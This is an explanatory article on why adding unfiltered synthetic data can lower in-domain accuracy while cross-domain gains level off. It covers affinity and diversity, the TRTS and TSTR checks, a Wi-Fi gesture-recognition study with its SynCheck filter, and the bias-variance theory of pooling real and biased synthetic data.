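# Why unfiltered synthetic training data can lower in-domain accuracy as its volume grows, while the gains from diversity level off

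## Synthetic training data, and what in-domain and cross-domain mean

Synthetic training data are examples that a computer program generates to train a machine-learning model, alongside or instead of real examples collected from the world. The program, called a generator, may be a physical simulator, but more often it is a generative model, which has learned from real data to produce new images, signals or text of the same kind. Developers use generators when real examples are scarce, private or expensive to label. The simplest way to use the output is unfiltered mixing, which means adding every generated example to the real training set.

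Adding unfiltered synthetic data to a training set often helps. But as the synthetic share rises, accuracy on the original kind of data may fall, while accuracy on a new kind of data may rise and then level off. Gong, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Can Speak for Itself*, found both a steady fall and a levelling-off when they trained models to recognise human gestures from Wi-Fi signals.

Both effects differ from model collapse, which *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes. In model collapse, generators learn from the output of earlier generators, and the rarer parts of the original data disappear. Here, a separate model, such as a classifier, learns from the generator's examples instead, and the harm can appear after a single round.

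### A classifier, a generator and a label that may be wrong

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained a classifier to sort photographs of skin into 27 conditions, from acne to melanoma. Their labelled photographs all came from one collection of 16,530 remote consultations in Hawaii and California, and some conditions and groups of patients had few examples. In one version of the experiment, they kept at most 100 training images of the less common sex.

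To fill such gaps they trained a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. The process is guided by a generation condition, which here was a diagnosis, sometimes with an attribute such as the patient's sex. If the condition was melanoma, they added the resulting image to the training set with the label "melanoma".

That label records what was requested, and in unfiltered mixing nobody checks whether the picture actually shows melanoma. *Fake it till you make it* (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in images made with the generator Stable Diffusion to imitate ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One ImageNet class is the papillon, a breed of toy spaniel. Because "papillon" is also French for butterfly, the prompt "papillon" produced butterflies, all labelled as dogs. Adding "toy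 spaniel" to the prompt fixed that class. Errors also occurred without ambiguous words. When the prompt also named a background, some images lacked the requested object.

It is hard to say how common such errors are, because experts disagree about real images too. Ktena and colleagues showed 488 generated skin images to each of three dermatologists, who judged about half of them good enough to diagnose. The dermatologists' first diagnosis matched the condition the image was meant to show 56% of the time, which is close to the 54% that a larger panel scored on real photographs of the same eight conditions.

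In *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence* (Kooper-Johnson, Lim and colleagues, 2025), six doctors named the requested condition for 41% of images from the general-purpose generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, compared with 72% for clinical photographs. Both generators are now old and each supplied only ten images, so the figures are a weak guide to current systems. This kind of check is impossible for some data, such as raw Wi-Fi signals, because no human can look at the signal and name the gesture.

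A few random labelling mistakes do little harm to most classifiers, but a generator's mistakes are more harmful because they tend to repeat. If a prompt for the dog breed "papillon" yields butterflies in the first hundred images, it will very likely yield butterflies in the next thousand.

### Affinity and diversity

Whether synthetic data helps depends partly on its affinity and diversity. Affinity is how closely the synthetic examples with a given label resemble real examples with that label. Diversity is how much of the variety in the real data the synthetic examples cover. Images of butterflies generated for the dog class "papillon" have low affinity, however lifelike they are. If a generator returned the same realistic image of a spaniel every time, its output would have high affinity but almost no diversity.

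Researchers use different names for affinity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) lists consistency, correctness, faithfulness, quality, similarity and validity. Work on text often uses "fidelity".

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, offer formulas that put numbers on the contrast. They designed them for text, but the arithmetic works wherever one can measure the distance between two examples. It needs three quantities:

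- *a*, the average distance from a synthetic example to the nearest real one;
- *W*, the smallest average distance that the synthetic examples would have to move in order to reproduce the real distribution exactly;
- *κ*, the average distance between two real examples picked at random.

Fidelity is then exp(−*a*/*κ*) and diversity is exp(−(*W* − *a*)/*κ*). Both equal 1 at best.

Suppose a skin condition has two equally common forms, at positions 0 and 10 on a scale of visual difference. Two random real photographs show different forms half the time, so *κ* is 5. Generator A draws the first form perfectly and never draws the second. Its images match real ones exactly, so *a* is 0 and fidelity is 1. But half of its images would have to move 10 units to supply the missing form, so *W* is 5 and diversity is about 0.37. Generator B draws both forms equally often but distorts them, placing them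 at −4 and 14. Its *a* and *W* are both 4, so fidelity is about 0.45 and diversity is 1.

Generators often have a setting that trades quality against diversity. In Stable Diffusion it is the guidance scale, which controls how strictly the image follows the prompt. Sariyildiz and colleagues lowered it from the default of 7.5 to 2 and got more varied images of slightly worse quality.

*Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) first paired the two terms, in a study of data augmentation, the older practice of rotating, cropping or otherwise distorting real examples. It defined affinity as the change in accuracy when a model trained on undistorted images was tested on distorted ones. Zero meant no shift, and a negative number meant that the distorted images differed from the training images in ways that lowered accuracy. Across more than 400 augmentations on two image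 collections, neither affinity nor diversity alone predicted the benefit of an augmentation well, but the two together predicted it much better.

Their measure of diversity, however, was the final training loss, which reflects how hard the augmented data were to fit. This differs from coverage because wrongly labelled examples are also hard to fit. A batch of butterflies labelled as dogs could score as diverse while adding nothing to the coverage of dogs.

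### Two checks: TRTS and TSTR

Researchers usually check the two properties by training a classifier on synthetic data and testing it on real data, or the reverse. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, introduced the names still used for these two checks.

Train on real, test on synthetic (TRTS) measures affinity by training a classifier on real data and counting how often its labels for the synthetic examples match the generation condition. Butterflies generated for the class "papillon", a dog breed, would fail this test because a classifier trained on real papillons would not label them as papillons. The test does not detect missing variety. *How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018) notes of its own version that a generator that has memorised a single training image will score very well.

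TRTS also depends on the classifier trained on real data. If real examples are scarce, which is the usual reason for wanting synthetic data, that classifier may be poor, and when it disagrees with a synthetic example's label, the mistake may be its own.

Train on synthetic, test on real (TSTR) reverses the order and probes diversity, since a classifier that has met only one form of a disease will tend to miss the others. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, applied this check to full-size ImageNet and called the result the classification accuracy score. (They credit at least four earlier groups with finding the idea independently.)

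The image generator BigGAN-deep has a setting that makes its output sharper and more uniform. A classifier trained on images generated at the most uniform setting labeled only 5.1% of real images correctly, compared with 42.7% at a more varied setting and 73.1% for a classifier trained on real images. Yet the most uniform images had the best Inception Score, a common automatic measure of image quality, and scored higher than even the real photographs.

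TSTR scores depend on more than diversity, though. Shmelkov and colleagues point out that accuracy also drops when the images are unrealistic or when the generator mixes up classes, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which fault caused the drop. A high score can also be misleading. Ravuri and Vinyals describe a generator that produces faithful examples part of the time and noise the rest. The noise looks like nothing in the real test set, so in principle a classifier can learn from the faithful examples and score well despite the noise.

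Gong and colleagues express affinity as how closely the generator matches reality on *p*(*x*|*y*), the distribution of examples *x* within a label *y*. They express diversity as how closely it matches reality on *p*(*y*|*x*), the distribution of labels for a given example. They prove that high affinity is sufficient for a good TRTS result and that high diversity is sufficient for a good TSTR result. So, given a sound classifier, a bad TRTS score rules out high affinity, but a good score does not establish it.

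### Two meanings of "in-domain" and "cross-domain"

A domain is a source of data with distinctive characteristics, such as a hospital, a type of scanner, a group of users or a style of image. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one it is tested on. Papers on synthetic data use "in-domain" and "cross-domain" in two ways, and the difference affects how to interpret their results.

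In the first usage, the terms describe the test data. An in-domain test uses real data from the same distribution as the real training data, and a cross-domain test uses real data from a different distribution. For the skin classifier, the in-domain test used held-out cases from Hawaii and California, and two cross-domain tests used photographs from Australia and Colombia. Medical papers usually call these tests "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution".

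In the second usage, the terms describe what the generator does. Gong and colleagues sort wireless generators into "in-domain amplification", which makes more examples of a domain that already has some, and "cross-domain transfer", which turns examples from one domain into examples of another. CsiGAN, for instance, converts gesture recordings from known users into recordings that should resemble those of a new user.

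The two meanings are easy to confuse. Gong and colleagues class RF-Diffusion, which generates radio signals, as in-domain. But *RF-Diffusion* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports both in-domain and cross-domain results, because it uses the terms to describe whether the training and test recordings share conditions such as the room, the position of the devices and the position of the person. "In-domain" figures for RF-Diffusion from the two papers therefore may not be comparable.

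The two meanings can also vary independently within a single study. Ktena and colleagues ran cross-domain tests on both skin photographs and chest X-rays. Their skin generator was trained on unlabelled photographs from the Australian and Colombian collections, so it had some information about the new domains. Their X-ray generator was trained without any data from the outside collection. A gain on the X-rays is therefore stronger evidence that synthetic variety helps with unfamiliar data, because the generator could not have leaked information about the target.

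In-domain and cross-domain tests may respond to different properties of the training data. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) reviewed work on training data made by language models. They concluded that quality, their closest term to affinity, mostly improves performance within the training distribution, while diversity mostly improves performance outside it.

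### What it means to use more synthetic data

The synthetic-to-real ratio is the number of synthetic examples divided by the number of real ones. A ratio of 5, or 500%, means five synthetic examples for each real one, so about 83% of the data is synthetic. Some papers give this share and call it a ratio. For example, Ktena and colleagues describe their histopathology mix as a "synthetic-to-real data ratio" of 50:50, which is a ratio of 1. Their best skin classifier used 75% synthetic images, which is a ratio of 3.

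There are three ways to reach a given share of synthetic data, and each is a different experiment. The table shows how each one reaches 75% synthetic, starting from 1,000 real images.

| Method | Real images kept | Synthetic images | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1,000 | 3,000 | The training set becomes four times as large |
| Replace | 250 | 750 | The model loses 750 real images |
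| Reweight | 1,000 | A pool of any size, drawn from 75% of the time | In a run of fixed length, the model sees each real image less often |

*RF-Diffusion* kept the real recordings fixed and added from 25% to 200% as many synthetic ones. The classification accuracy score instead comes from a classifier trained only on synthetic data. Ktena and colleagues reweighted the two kinds of data by drawing a real example with probability *α* and a synthetic one otherwise, so the model minimised *α* times the average loss on real data plus (1 − *α*) times the average loss on synthetic data.

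Adding synthetic data has the same effect on the balance of the loss. At a synthetic-to-real ratio *r*, with every example counted equally, real data carry a weight of 1/(1 + *r*), which is one half at a ratio of 1 and one sixth at a ratio of 5. Over-reliance means that the synthetic data dominate and the model fits the generator's errors at the expense of the real data. Extra synthetic examples reduce random error, but not errors that every batch shares.

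Results from replacing real data with synthetic data may not hold when synthetic data is added to real data. When Ravuri and Vinyals used BigGAN-deep images to replace ImageNet, the most uniform images were by far the worst. When they kept all the real photographs and added generated ones, some of the most uniform images raised top-5 accuracy (how often the true class is among the model's five best guesses) by about 0.2 percentage points, while the more varied images lowered it. They suggest, probably correctly, that the real photographs already supplied the variety, so the added images needed to be accurate rather than varied.

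## The wireless-sensing experiment that found both effects

Wi-Fi signals can reveal a gesture because a moving hand changes how radio waves bounce around a room. A receiver records the changes as channel state information (CSI), the strength and phase of the signal on a few dozen narrow frequency bands, measured each time a data packet arrives. Software often turns the CSI into a Doppler spectrogram, a picture of how fast the hand or body moves towards or away from the receiver over time. Large collections of labelled recordings are rare. Hou and Wu (2024) point out in *RFBoost* that researchers have to label each recording as they make it.

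Gong and colleagues presented their study of synthetic Wi-Fi recordings in June 2025 at MobiSys, a conference on mobile computing. The study has two experiments, which use the same classifier design but differ in most other ways.

The "cross-domain" experiment uses SignFi, a dataset of 150 sign-language gestures performed by five people. Its generator, CsiGAN, imitates recordings of a new user. CsiGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to produce examples that another cannot distinguish from real ones. Its training data covered only some of the gestures, but the test covered all 150.

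The "in-domain" experiment used the six most common gestures from Widar, a larger collection, performed by 15 people in three rooms. Here the generator was RF-Diffusion, a diffusion model conditioned on the gesture, the direction the person faces and the arrangement of the antennas. Its training data covered all six gestures.

| | SignFi experiment | Widar experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the study | Cross-domain | In-domain |
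| Generator | CsiGAN | RF-Diffusion |
| Gestures to tell apart | 150 | 6 |
| Real training samples | 1,000 | 13,275 |
| Real samples per gesture | About 7 | About 2,200 |
| Passes through the training set | 100 | 10 |

In both cases the classifier was ResNet34, a standard 34-layer network originally designed for images. The training set always included the real recordings, and the synthetic ones were added to them.

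### Scoring affinity and diversity with margins

TRTS and TSTR each produce an accuracy, and an accuracy on six gestures is hard to compare with an accuracy on 150. Gong and colleagues therefore used the margin, which measures how strongly a classifier prefers an example's label to the best alternative:

Margin(*x*, *y*) = *z*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x*) − max<sub>*i*≠*y*</sub> *z*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)

Here *z*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is the classifier's confidence that example *x* belongs to class *i*, and *y* is the example's label. For a synthetic example, the label is the condition used to generate it. Gong and colleagues illustrate the formula with pictures of cats and dogs. If a classifier gives a picture labelled "cat" a confidence of 0.7 for cat and 0.2 for dog, the margin is 0.5. If it gives 0.3 for cat and 0.6 for dog, the margin is −0.3. A negative margin means the classifier would have chosen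 a different label.

They scored affinity with a TRTS test (train on real, test on synthetic) and diversity with a TSTR test (train on synthetic, test on real). In both tests, they compared the distribution of the classifier's margins on the test data with the distribution of its margins on its training data. If the two distributions match, the classifier handles the new examples about as well as the ones it learned from.

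Classifiers usually do somewhat worse on new examples, even from the same source, so the test margins needed a correction. Gong and colleagues set aside part of the training data, measured how its average margin differed from the training average, and shifted the test margins by that difference. If the average margin were 0.8 on the training data and 0.6 on the part set aside, they would add 0.2 to every test margin before comparing. Across different classifiers and training lengths, the correction cut the variation in the scores from 13.5% to 5.9%.

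The final score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ more, so lower scores are better. The table also gives the scores after filtering with SynCheck, the method Gong and colleagues propose.

| Synthetic data | Affinity score, unfiltered | Affinity score, filtered | Diversity score, unfiltered | Diversity score, filtered |
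|---|---|---|---|---|
| CsiGAN (SignFi) | 0.503 | 0.215 | 0.640 | 0.657 |
| RF-Diffusion (Widar) | 0.694 | 0.489 | 0.135 | 0.176 |

Both generators had poor affinity, and RF-Diffusion's was worse. RF-Diffusion's diversity was good, but CsiGAN's was uneven. The classifier trained on CsiGAN's output had margins close to the training margins for the best 40% or so of the examples, but well below them for the rest.

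RF-Diffusion scored well on diversity, but when Gong and colleagues trained a classifier on its output, about 20% of the classifier's margins were negative on its own training data. This is odd because large networks can usually fit their training data. Gong and colleagues attribute it to confused labels, meaning that similar signals carried different generation conditions. The short training run of ten passes through the data might also have left some examples unlearned. But the classifiers trained on real data had mostly positive training margins, so the synthetic data were at least harder to fit.

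These negative margins also weaken RF-Diffusion's diversity score of 0.135 as evidence of wide coverage. The score depends on how closely training margins match test margins, whatever their level, so a classifier that performs equally poorly on its training data and on real data would still score well.

Gong and colleagues checked that the margin scores track accuracy. For affinity, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the synthetic data. The scores correlated with accuracy at 0.900, compared with 0.864 for plain TRTS accuracy, but that difference means little with only six noise levels. For diversity, they varied the number of synthetic examples from 10% to 100% of the real data, which assumes that a larger batch is more diverse. The correlation was 0.864 for the margin score and 0.540 for TSTR accuracy, a more convincing difference.

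### Why the synthetic signals were poor

The two generators seem to have failed for different reasons. When Gong and colleagues split CsiGAN's diversity results by gesture, the margins matched well for gestures in its training data and poorly for the others. CsiGAN had not learned how the missing gestures change the signal, so naming one in the generation condition did little to guide its output.

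RF-Diffusion learned to generate CSI that looked real, but the Doppler spectrograms computed from it did not resemble real ones. A small error in the CSI can apparently become a large error when the signal is converted into the features that matter for recognising movement. Gong and colleagues show this with an example but do not measure it across the collection, so it remains a plausible explanation for RF-Diffusion's problem. If it is right, the error would recur in every batch.

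### Accuracy at equal volume and beyond

Adding an equal number of unfiltered synthetic recordings to the real ones raised accuracy on SignFi by 3 percentage points and lowered it on Widar by 2. Gong and colleagues also tried three filters. The simplest kept synthetic examples with high structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look. Another used the TRTS check, which discards an example if a classifier trained on real data disagrees with the condition used to generate it. SynCheck, their own method, both filters and relabels the examples.

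| Training data | Accuracy on SignFi | Accuracy on Widar |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Real plus unfiltered synthetic | 76.2% | 70.5% |
| Real plus synthetic filtered by SSIM | 74.5% | 72.6% |
| Real plus synthetic filtered by TRTS | 81.0% | 73.0% |
| Real plus synthetic filtered by SynCheck | 82.7% | 75.6% |

On SignFi, filtering by visual similarity (SSIM) did worse than no filtering, perhaps because it removed recordings that looked unusual but were useful. The TRTS filter did much better there and achieved most of SynCheck's gain.

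Gong and colleagues then varied the amount of synthetic data from 0% to 500% of the real data, in steps of 50%. On SignFi, they report that accuracy with unfiltered mixing generally rose, then levelled off past 150%. On Widar, they report that accuracy consistently degraded, and at 500% it was 13.4% lower than with real data alone.

That 13.4% is almost certainly a relative drop, which would put accuracy at about 63%. The study's other percentages are relative too. For instance, SynCheck's rise from 72.5% to 75.6% on Widar is reported as a 4.3% improvement. A drop of 13.4 percentage points would mean about 59%, but the lowest mark on the chart is 60%.

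Judging by the few accuracies printed in the text, both curves are less smooth than described. On SignFi, unfiltered mixing gave 76.8% with 50% synthetic data and 76.2% with 100%. At least part of the gain had therefore come by 50%, and accuracy didn't rise at every step. On Widar, accuracy fell by 2 points to 70.5% with 50% synthetic data, was the same with 100%, and lost nearly 8 more points somewhere between 100% and 500%. Gong and colleagues print single accuracies without a margin of error, so differences of half a point may be due to chance.

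The paper swaps the two experiments when it reports the 50% results, giving 76.8% as the in-domain accuracy and 70.5% as the cross-domain accuracy. A cross-domain accuracy of 70.5% on SignFi would be well below the 73.2% from real data alone, but the paper reports that unfiltered data helped there. The same sentence in the paper gives SynCheck an in-domain accuracy of 81.8%, which is above the highest mark on the in-domain chart, 80%.

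Another sentence in the paper places the harm in the wrong experiment. Unfiltered mixing helped in the cross-domain experiment, on SignFi, and hurt in the in-domain one, on Widar. But the sentence attributes "performance degradation" to poor affinity in the cross-domain case and credits diversity with partly making up for it in the in-domain case. The paper's introduction also links the degradation to data that lacked both affinity and diversity, although the Widar data had a good diversity score.

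### How SynCheck filters and relabels

SynCheck treats the real recordings as labelled data and the synthetic ones as unlabelled data. It ignores the generation condition and uses the classifier to infer which gesture each synthetic recording shows. It trains the classifier alongside a one-vs-all detector for each gesture. The detector for "push", for example, estimates whether a recording is a push (an inlier) or anything else (an outlier). The classifier and detectors share an underlying network.

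1. The classifier learns from the real recordings in the usual way. The detectors learn from them too, through the loss −log *g*<sup>*y*</sup>(inlier | *x*) − min<sub>*j*≠*y*</sub> log *g*<sup>*j*</sup>(outlier | *x*), where *g*<sup>*j*</sup> is the detector for gesture *j*. The first term is small when the detector for the correct gesture accepts the recording. The other term penalises whichever wrong detector comes closest to accepting it. (The equation as printed has the codes for inlier and outlier the wrong way round.)
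2. The synthetic recordings join in without labels. SynCheck adds a little random noise to each and penalises the network if its outputs change, since noise should not turn one gesture into another. A further penalty discourages the detectors from giving undecided answers.
3. For each synthetic recording, the classifier picks the most likely gesture, and the detector for that gesture accepts or rejects the recording. SynCheck drops rejected recordings. Accepted ones receive the classifier's choice as their label, known as a pseudo-label.
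4. SynCheck distorts the accepted recordings in ways that should preserve the gesture, such as changing the length of the time windows behind the spectrogram. The classifier then trains on the distorted versions with their pseudo-labels. Steps 3 and 4 repeat as the classifier improves.

Suppose a signal is generated under the condition "push" but looks like a sweep. Unfiltered mixing would teach the classifier that this signal is a push. The TRTS filter would discard it. SynCheck could keep it as an example of a sweep, preserving some of the variety that a plain filter would lose.

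Most of this design already appeared in *OpenMatch* (2021), which combined a shared network, a classifier and one-vs-all detectors to learn from unlabelled data that might include unknown classes. It also trained the detectors to give consistent outputs. SynCheck adds the use of synthetic data as the unlabelled part and distortions designed for wireless signals. The main extra requirement is memory, which rises from 338 to 606 megabytes per training batch. The finished classifier runs without the detectors.

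Gong and colleagues removed parts of SynCheck to see which ones mattered. Without the loss that trains the detectors on real data, accuracy on SignFi dropped from 82.7% to 76.0%, about the same as unfiltered mixing. On Widar it dropped only from 75.6% to 74.6%, still 4 points above unfiltered mixing. Spotting outliers was therefore essential on SignFi, where the generator had to produce gestures it had never learned. On Widar, most of the benefit came from other parts of the method, probably including no longer using generation conditions as labels. Removing the penalties for inconsistent and undecided outputs lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on SignFi and 0.5 on Widar.

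In another variation, they kept SynCheck's filter but labeled the accepted recordings with their generation conditions. Accuracy fell in both experiments, so even for recordings that passed the filter, the classifier's own labels were more useful than the generation conditions. The conditions were still useful for generating the data, since accuracy also fell with generators that took no condition.

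Accuracy on real recordings is a better test of SynCheck's filtering than the affinity scores. Those scores improved by 57% for CsiGAN and 30% for RF-Diffusion, but some improvement was almost guaranteed, because SynCheck selects and labels recordings with a classifier that has learned from real data, and the affinity score also comes from such a classifier. RF-Diffusion's diversity score worsened by 30%, though from a very good starting point.

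### Testing the explanation

Gong and colleagues explain the two curves through affinity and diversity. They argue that more synthetic data added diversity on SignFi until there was little left to gain. On Widar, in their account, the added diversity could not make up for poor affinity, and relying too heavily on synthetic data shifted the training set away from the real distribution.

The claim about affinity is well supported because the experiment compared the filters using the same generator, real data and test. On Widar, the TRTS filter only removed recordings, yet it raised accuracy from 70.5% to 73.0%. The smaller number of synthetic recordings does not easily explain the gain, since unfiltered mixing gave the same 70.5% with half as many. Gong and colleagues also report that the filtered methods did not lose accuracy as the volume grew. The recordings that failed the filter probably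 caused most of the loss in accuracy.

SynCheck's own results are harder to interpret because it also distorts the accepted recordings during training. Hou and Wu, whose method is one source of these distortions, applied similar ones to real Widar recordings and reported an average in-domain gain of 4.23% without any synthetic data. SynCheck's gain over real data alone on Widar was 4.3%. Gong and colleagues did not test real data with the same distortions, so some of that gain may come from the distortions rather than the synthetic data. The gain also did not grow with the volume of synthetic data. SynCheck's accuracy was 75.5% with 50% synthetic data, 75.6% with 100%, and about the same with 500%.

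Evidence for the diversity part is thinner. Gong and colleagues tracked diversity only up to 100% synthetic data, but the levelling-off on SignFi began at 150%, so they didn't measure whether variety had stopped growing by then. The curve could also have flattened because the harm from bad labels cancelled out the benefit of extra variety. Against that alternative, the gains from filtered data also slowed once the synthetic data passed 100%, even though filtering had removed many of the bad examples.

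The weakest part is the contrast between domains. The SignFi and Widar experiments differ in generator, collection, number of gestures, amount of real data and length of training, and any of these could explain the different curves. A fairer comparison would use one generator and one collection and change only the test. The paper that introduced RF-Diffusion did this with Widar data, using two gesture recognisers: Widar3.0, which shares its name with the collection and first converts the signal into physical features, and EI, which works on the raw signal.

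*RF-Diffusion* reports that accuracy rose and then declined in all four combinations of recogniser and test. In the in-domain test, Widar3.0 peaked at 93.4% with 50% synthetic data and EI at 89.1% with 75%. In the cross-domain test, Widar3.0 peaked at 92.7% with 100% and EI at 83.8% with 125%. Both recognisers therefore benefited from more synthetic data when the test came from a new domain, which agrees with the general idea behind Gong and colleagues' account. But in-domain accuracy rose before it fell, and cross-domain accuracy eventually declined instead of levelling off.

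The two studies disagree most directly about the effect of adding as much synthetic data as real data. *RF-Diffusion* reports that this raised in-domain accuracy by 1.8% for Widar3.0 and 8.7% for EI, while Gong and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy with the same generator. Their version of the generator may have been worse, because the original data-preparation code was not public and so they divided the recordings differently. The diagnosis about Doppler spectrograms may also explain some of the gap, since EI skips the conversion into physical features and gained much more than Widar3.0. *RF-Diffusion* attributes that difference partly to the conversion and partly to EI's greater need for data.

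The pattern reversed with a weaker generator in the same paper. Synthetic data from DCGAN, an older generative adversarial network, clearly improved accuracy in the in-domain test but could lower it in the cross-domain test.

It is also unclear whether Gong and colleagues' Widar test was in-domain in the usual sense. They took their data split from Hou and Wu, whose main test uses three of Widar's six receivers for training and the other three for testing. The released code, aiot-lab's *RFBoost*, also runs this cross-receiver test by default. Hou and Wu ran in-domain tests too, and Gong and colleagues do not say which split they used.

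Their accuracy with real data alone, 72.5%, looks more like a result from a test on unfamiliar receivers. Hou and Wu's best result on unfamiliar receivers was 79.6%, while *RF-Diffusion* reports in-domain peaks of around 90%. The classifiers differ, so this is only a hint. But if the test did use new receivers, the decline reported as in-domain happened under a distribution shift, and the study contains no ordinary in-domain test.

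The SignFi test has a smaller ambiguity. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CsiGAN*, tested on a user whose labelled recordings they had kept out of training. In one version, the generator could also learn from some of that user's unlabelled recordings, and in another it had none. Gong and colleagues say they followed the original design but don't specify which version. If they used the first, some of the gain may have come from information about the new user rather than from greater variety.

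The amount of real data may be the most important difference. The SignFi classifier had only about seven real recordings per gesture, so even flawed synthetic examples could help. The Widar classifier had about 2,200 per gesture, so there was less to gain and the same kind of flaw could do net harm, as the theory of mixing real and biased data predicts. Repeating the Widar experiment with the same trained generator but only a few dozen real recordings would show how much of the contrast comes from the amount of real data alone.

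## Theory of mixing real and biased synthetic data

In most theory about mixed training data, extra synthetic examples reduce random error but add error that they all share. This trade-off appears even in estimating a single number.

### Estimating an average from a mixed sample

Suppose a researcher estimates the average of some quantity from *n* real measurements, each equal to the true average plus random noise with a variance of 1. A generator supplies *m* synthetic measurements that are just as noisy but centre on a value that differs from the true average by *b*. The researcher then takes the mean of all the measurements, real and synthetic.

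Part of the resulting error is chance. Its expected square, called the variance of the estimate, is 1/(*n* + *m*), so it shrinks as the pool grows. The rest is bias, the error that would remain if the researcher repeated the exercise many times and averaged the results. Synthetic measurements make up a share *s* = *m*/(*n* + *m*) of the pool, so they pull the mean off by *s* × *b*. Together:

Expected squared error = 1/(*n* + *m*) + (*s* × *b*)²

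Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, use the same model to explain why simple pooling can fail. With 100 real measurements and *b* = 0.2, it gives these errors:

| Synthetic measurements | Synthetic-to-real ratio | Variance | Squared bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.0003 | 0.0094 |
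| 50 | 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.0044 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0150 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.0017 | 0.0278 | 0.0294 |
| Unlimited | – | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |

As synthetic data is added, the error falls a little and then rises. A few synthetic measurements help because they reduce the variance at once while adding only a small bias, whose square is tiny. At a ratio of 5, the error is almost three times what it was with real data alone.

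The error is lowest when the synthetic share is 1/(2*nb*²), and synthetic data does net harm once the share passes 1/(*nb*²). In the example, these shares are 12.5% and 25%, or about 14 and 33 synthetic measurements. An experiment that raised the ratio in steps of 0.5, as Gong and colleagues did with Wi-Fi recordings, would miss this dip in error and show only worsening results.

If *nb*² is below one half, the error keeps falling however much synthetic data the researcher adds, so the curve is not U-shaped. With 100 real measurements, this happens when *b* is less than about 0.07.

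The same generator can help a small project and harm a large one because the error depends on *n*. For a better generator, with *b* = 0.1 and a ratio of 5, adding synthetic data lowers the error from 0.010 to 0.0086 with 100 real measurements, but raises it from 0.001 to 0.0071 with 1,000. The squared bias is 0.0069 in both cases, but the larger sample had little random error to remove. The wireless results fit this pattern, since synthetic data helped on SignFi, where real recordings were scarce, and hurt on Widar.

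The mean minimises a loss, the total squared distance to all the measurements. In this model, over-relying on synthetic data means giving it more weight in that loss than its bias justifies.

### One generator, two tests

In the cross-domain case, the researcher wants the average for a different population. If the real measurements miss that average by *c* and the synthetic measurements miss it by *b* in the same direction, the bias of the pooled mean is (1 − *s*) × *c* + *s* × *b*.

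For example, suppose the new population's average is 0, real measurements are centred on 0.5 and synthetic ones on 0.2. In an in-domain test, the correct answer is the original population's average, 0.5, so the generator is off by 0.3. The table shows the results of both tests for a pool with 100 real measurements.

| Synthetic measurements | Error on the new population | Error on the original population |
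|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.260 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.128 | 0.028 |
| 500 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Unlimited | 0.040 | 0.090 |

The same generator helps in one test and hurts in the other. To help on the new population, its data only have to be closer to that population than the real measurements are.

The cross-domain error also levels off, at 0.04, because the synthetic share cannot exceed 100%, and even at 100% the generator's bias of 0.2 remains. Loss of diversity cannot be the cause, because every synthetic measurement is a fresh draw with as much spread as a real one. A plateau in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a generator has run out of variety, although a lack of variety can also cause plateaus.

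The direction of the bias also matters. If the synthetic measurements centred on −0.2 instead of 0.2, the two biases would cancel at a ratio of 2.5. The error would fall to about 0.003 and then climb back to 0.04. A similar cancellation may explain why cross-domain accuracy in the original *RF-Diffusion* study rose and then declined, though nobody has measured the direction of that generator's errors.

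### Choosing the weight

Pooling ties the weight of the synthetic data to its volume. The researcher could instead average each kind of data separately and combine the two averages, giving the synthetic one a weight *w*. The expected squared error then becomes:

*w*²*b*² + *w*²/*m* + (1 − *w*)²/*n*

Jain and colleagues derive the best weight for the synthetic data, which here is (1/*n*) / (*b*² + 1/*m* + 1/*n*). In the in-domain example with *b* = 0.2 and 500 synthetic measurements, the weight is 0.19 instead of the 0.83 that simple pooling gives, so each real measurement counts as much as 21 synthetic ones. The error drops from 0.029 under pooling to 0.0081, which is also below the 0.010 from real data alone.

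In this model, synthetic data given the best weight never raises the expected error, however biased the generator is. Jain and colleagues trace this result to Stein's paradox, in which pulling several estimated averages towards an arbitrary point can make them more accurate overall. The gain shrinks as the amount of real data grows. For *b* = 0.1 and unlimited synthetic data, the best weight halves the error with 100 real measurements but cuts it by only 9% with 1,000.

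The best weight depends on *b*, which the researcher doesn't know. Jain and colleagues suggest trying several weights and keeping the one that does best on held-out real data. They tested this by adding Rotten Tomatoes film reviews to a training set from IMDb. With a well-chosen weight, error fell as either set grew. When the sets were pooled without weighting, adding more Rotten Tomatoes reviews could increase error. People wrote both sets, so the test supports the account of bias and weight but doesn't include synthetic data.

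### What the generator knows

The worked model assumes that synthetic measurements carry information that the real ones lack, which is often false. If the generator has learned only from the same 100 real measurements, its output repeats their random error and adds its own bias. The error of the pooled mean is then 1/*n* + *s*²*b*² + *s*²/*m*, which is always above 1/*n*, so the dip disappears. Ten synthetic measurements would raise the error from 0.010 to 0.011.

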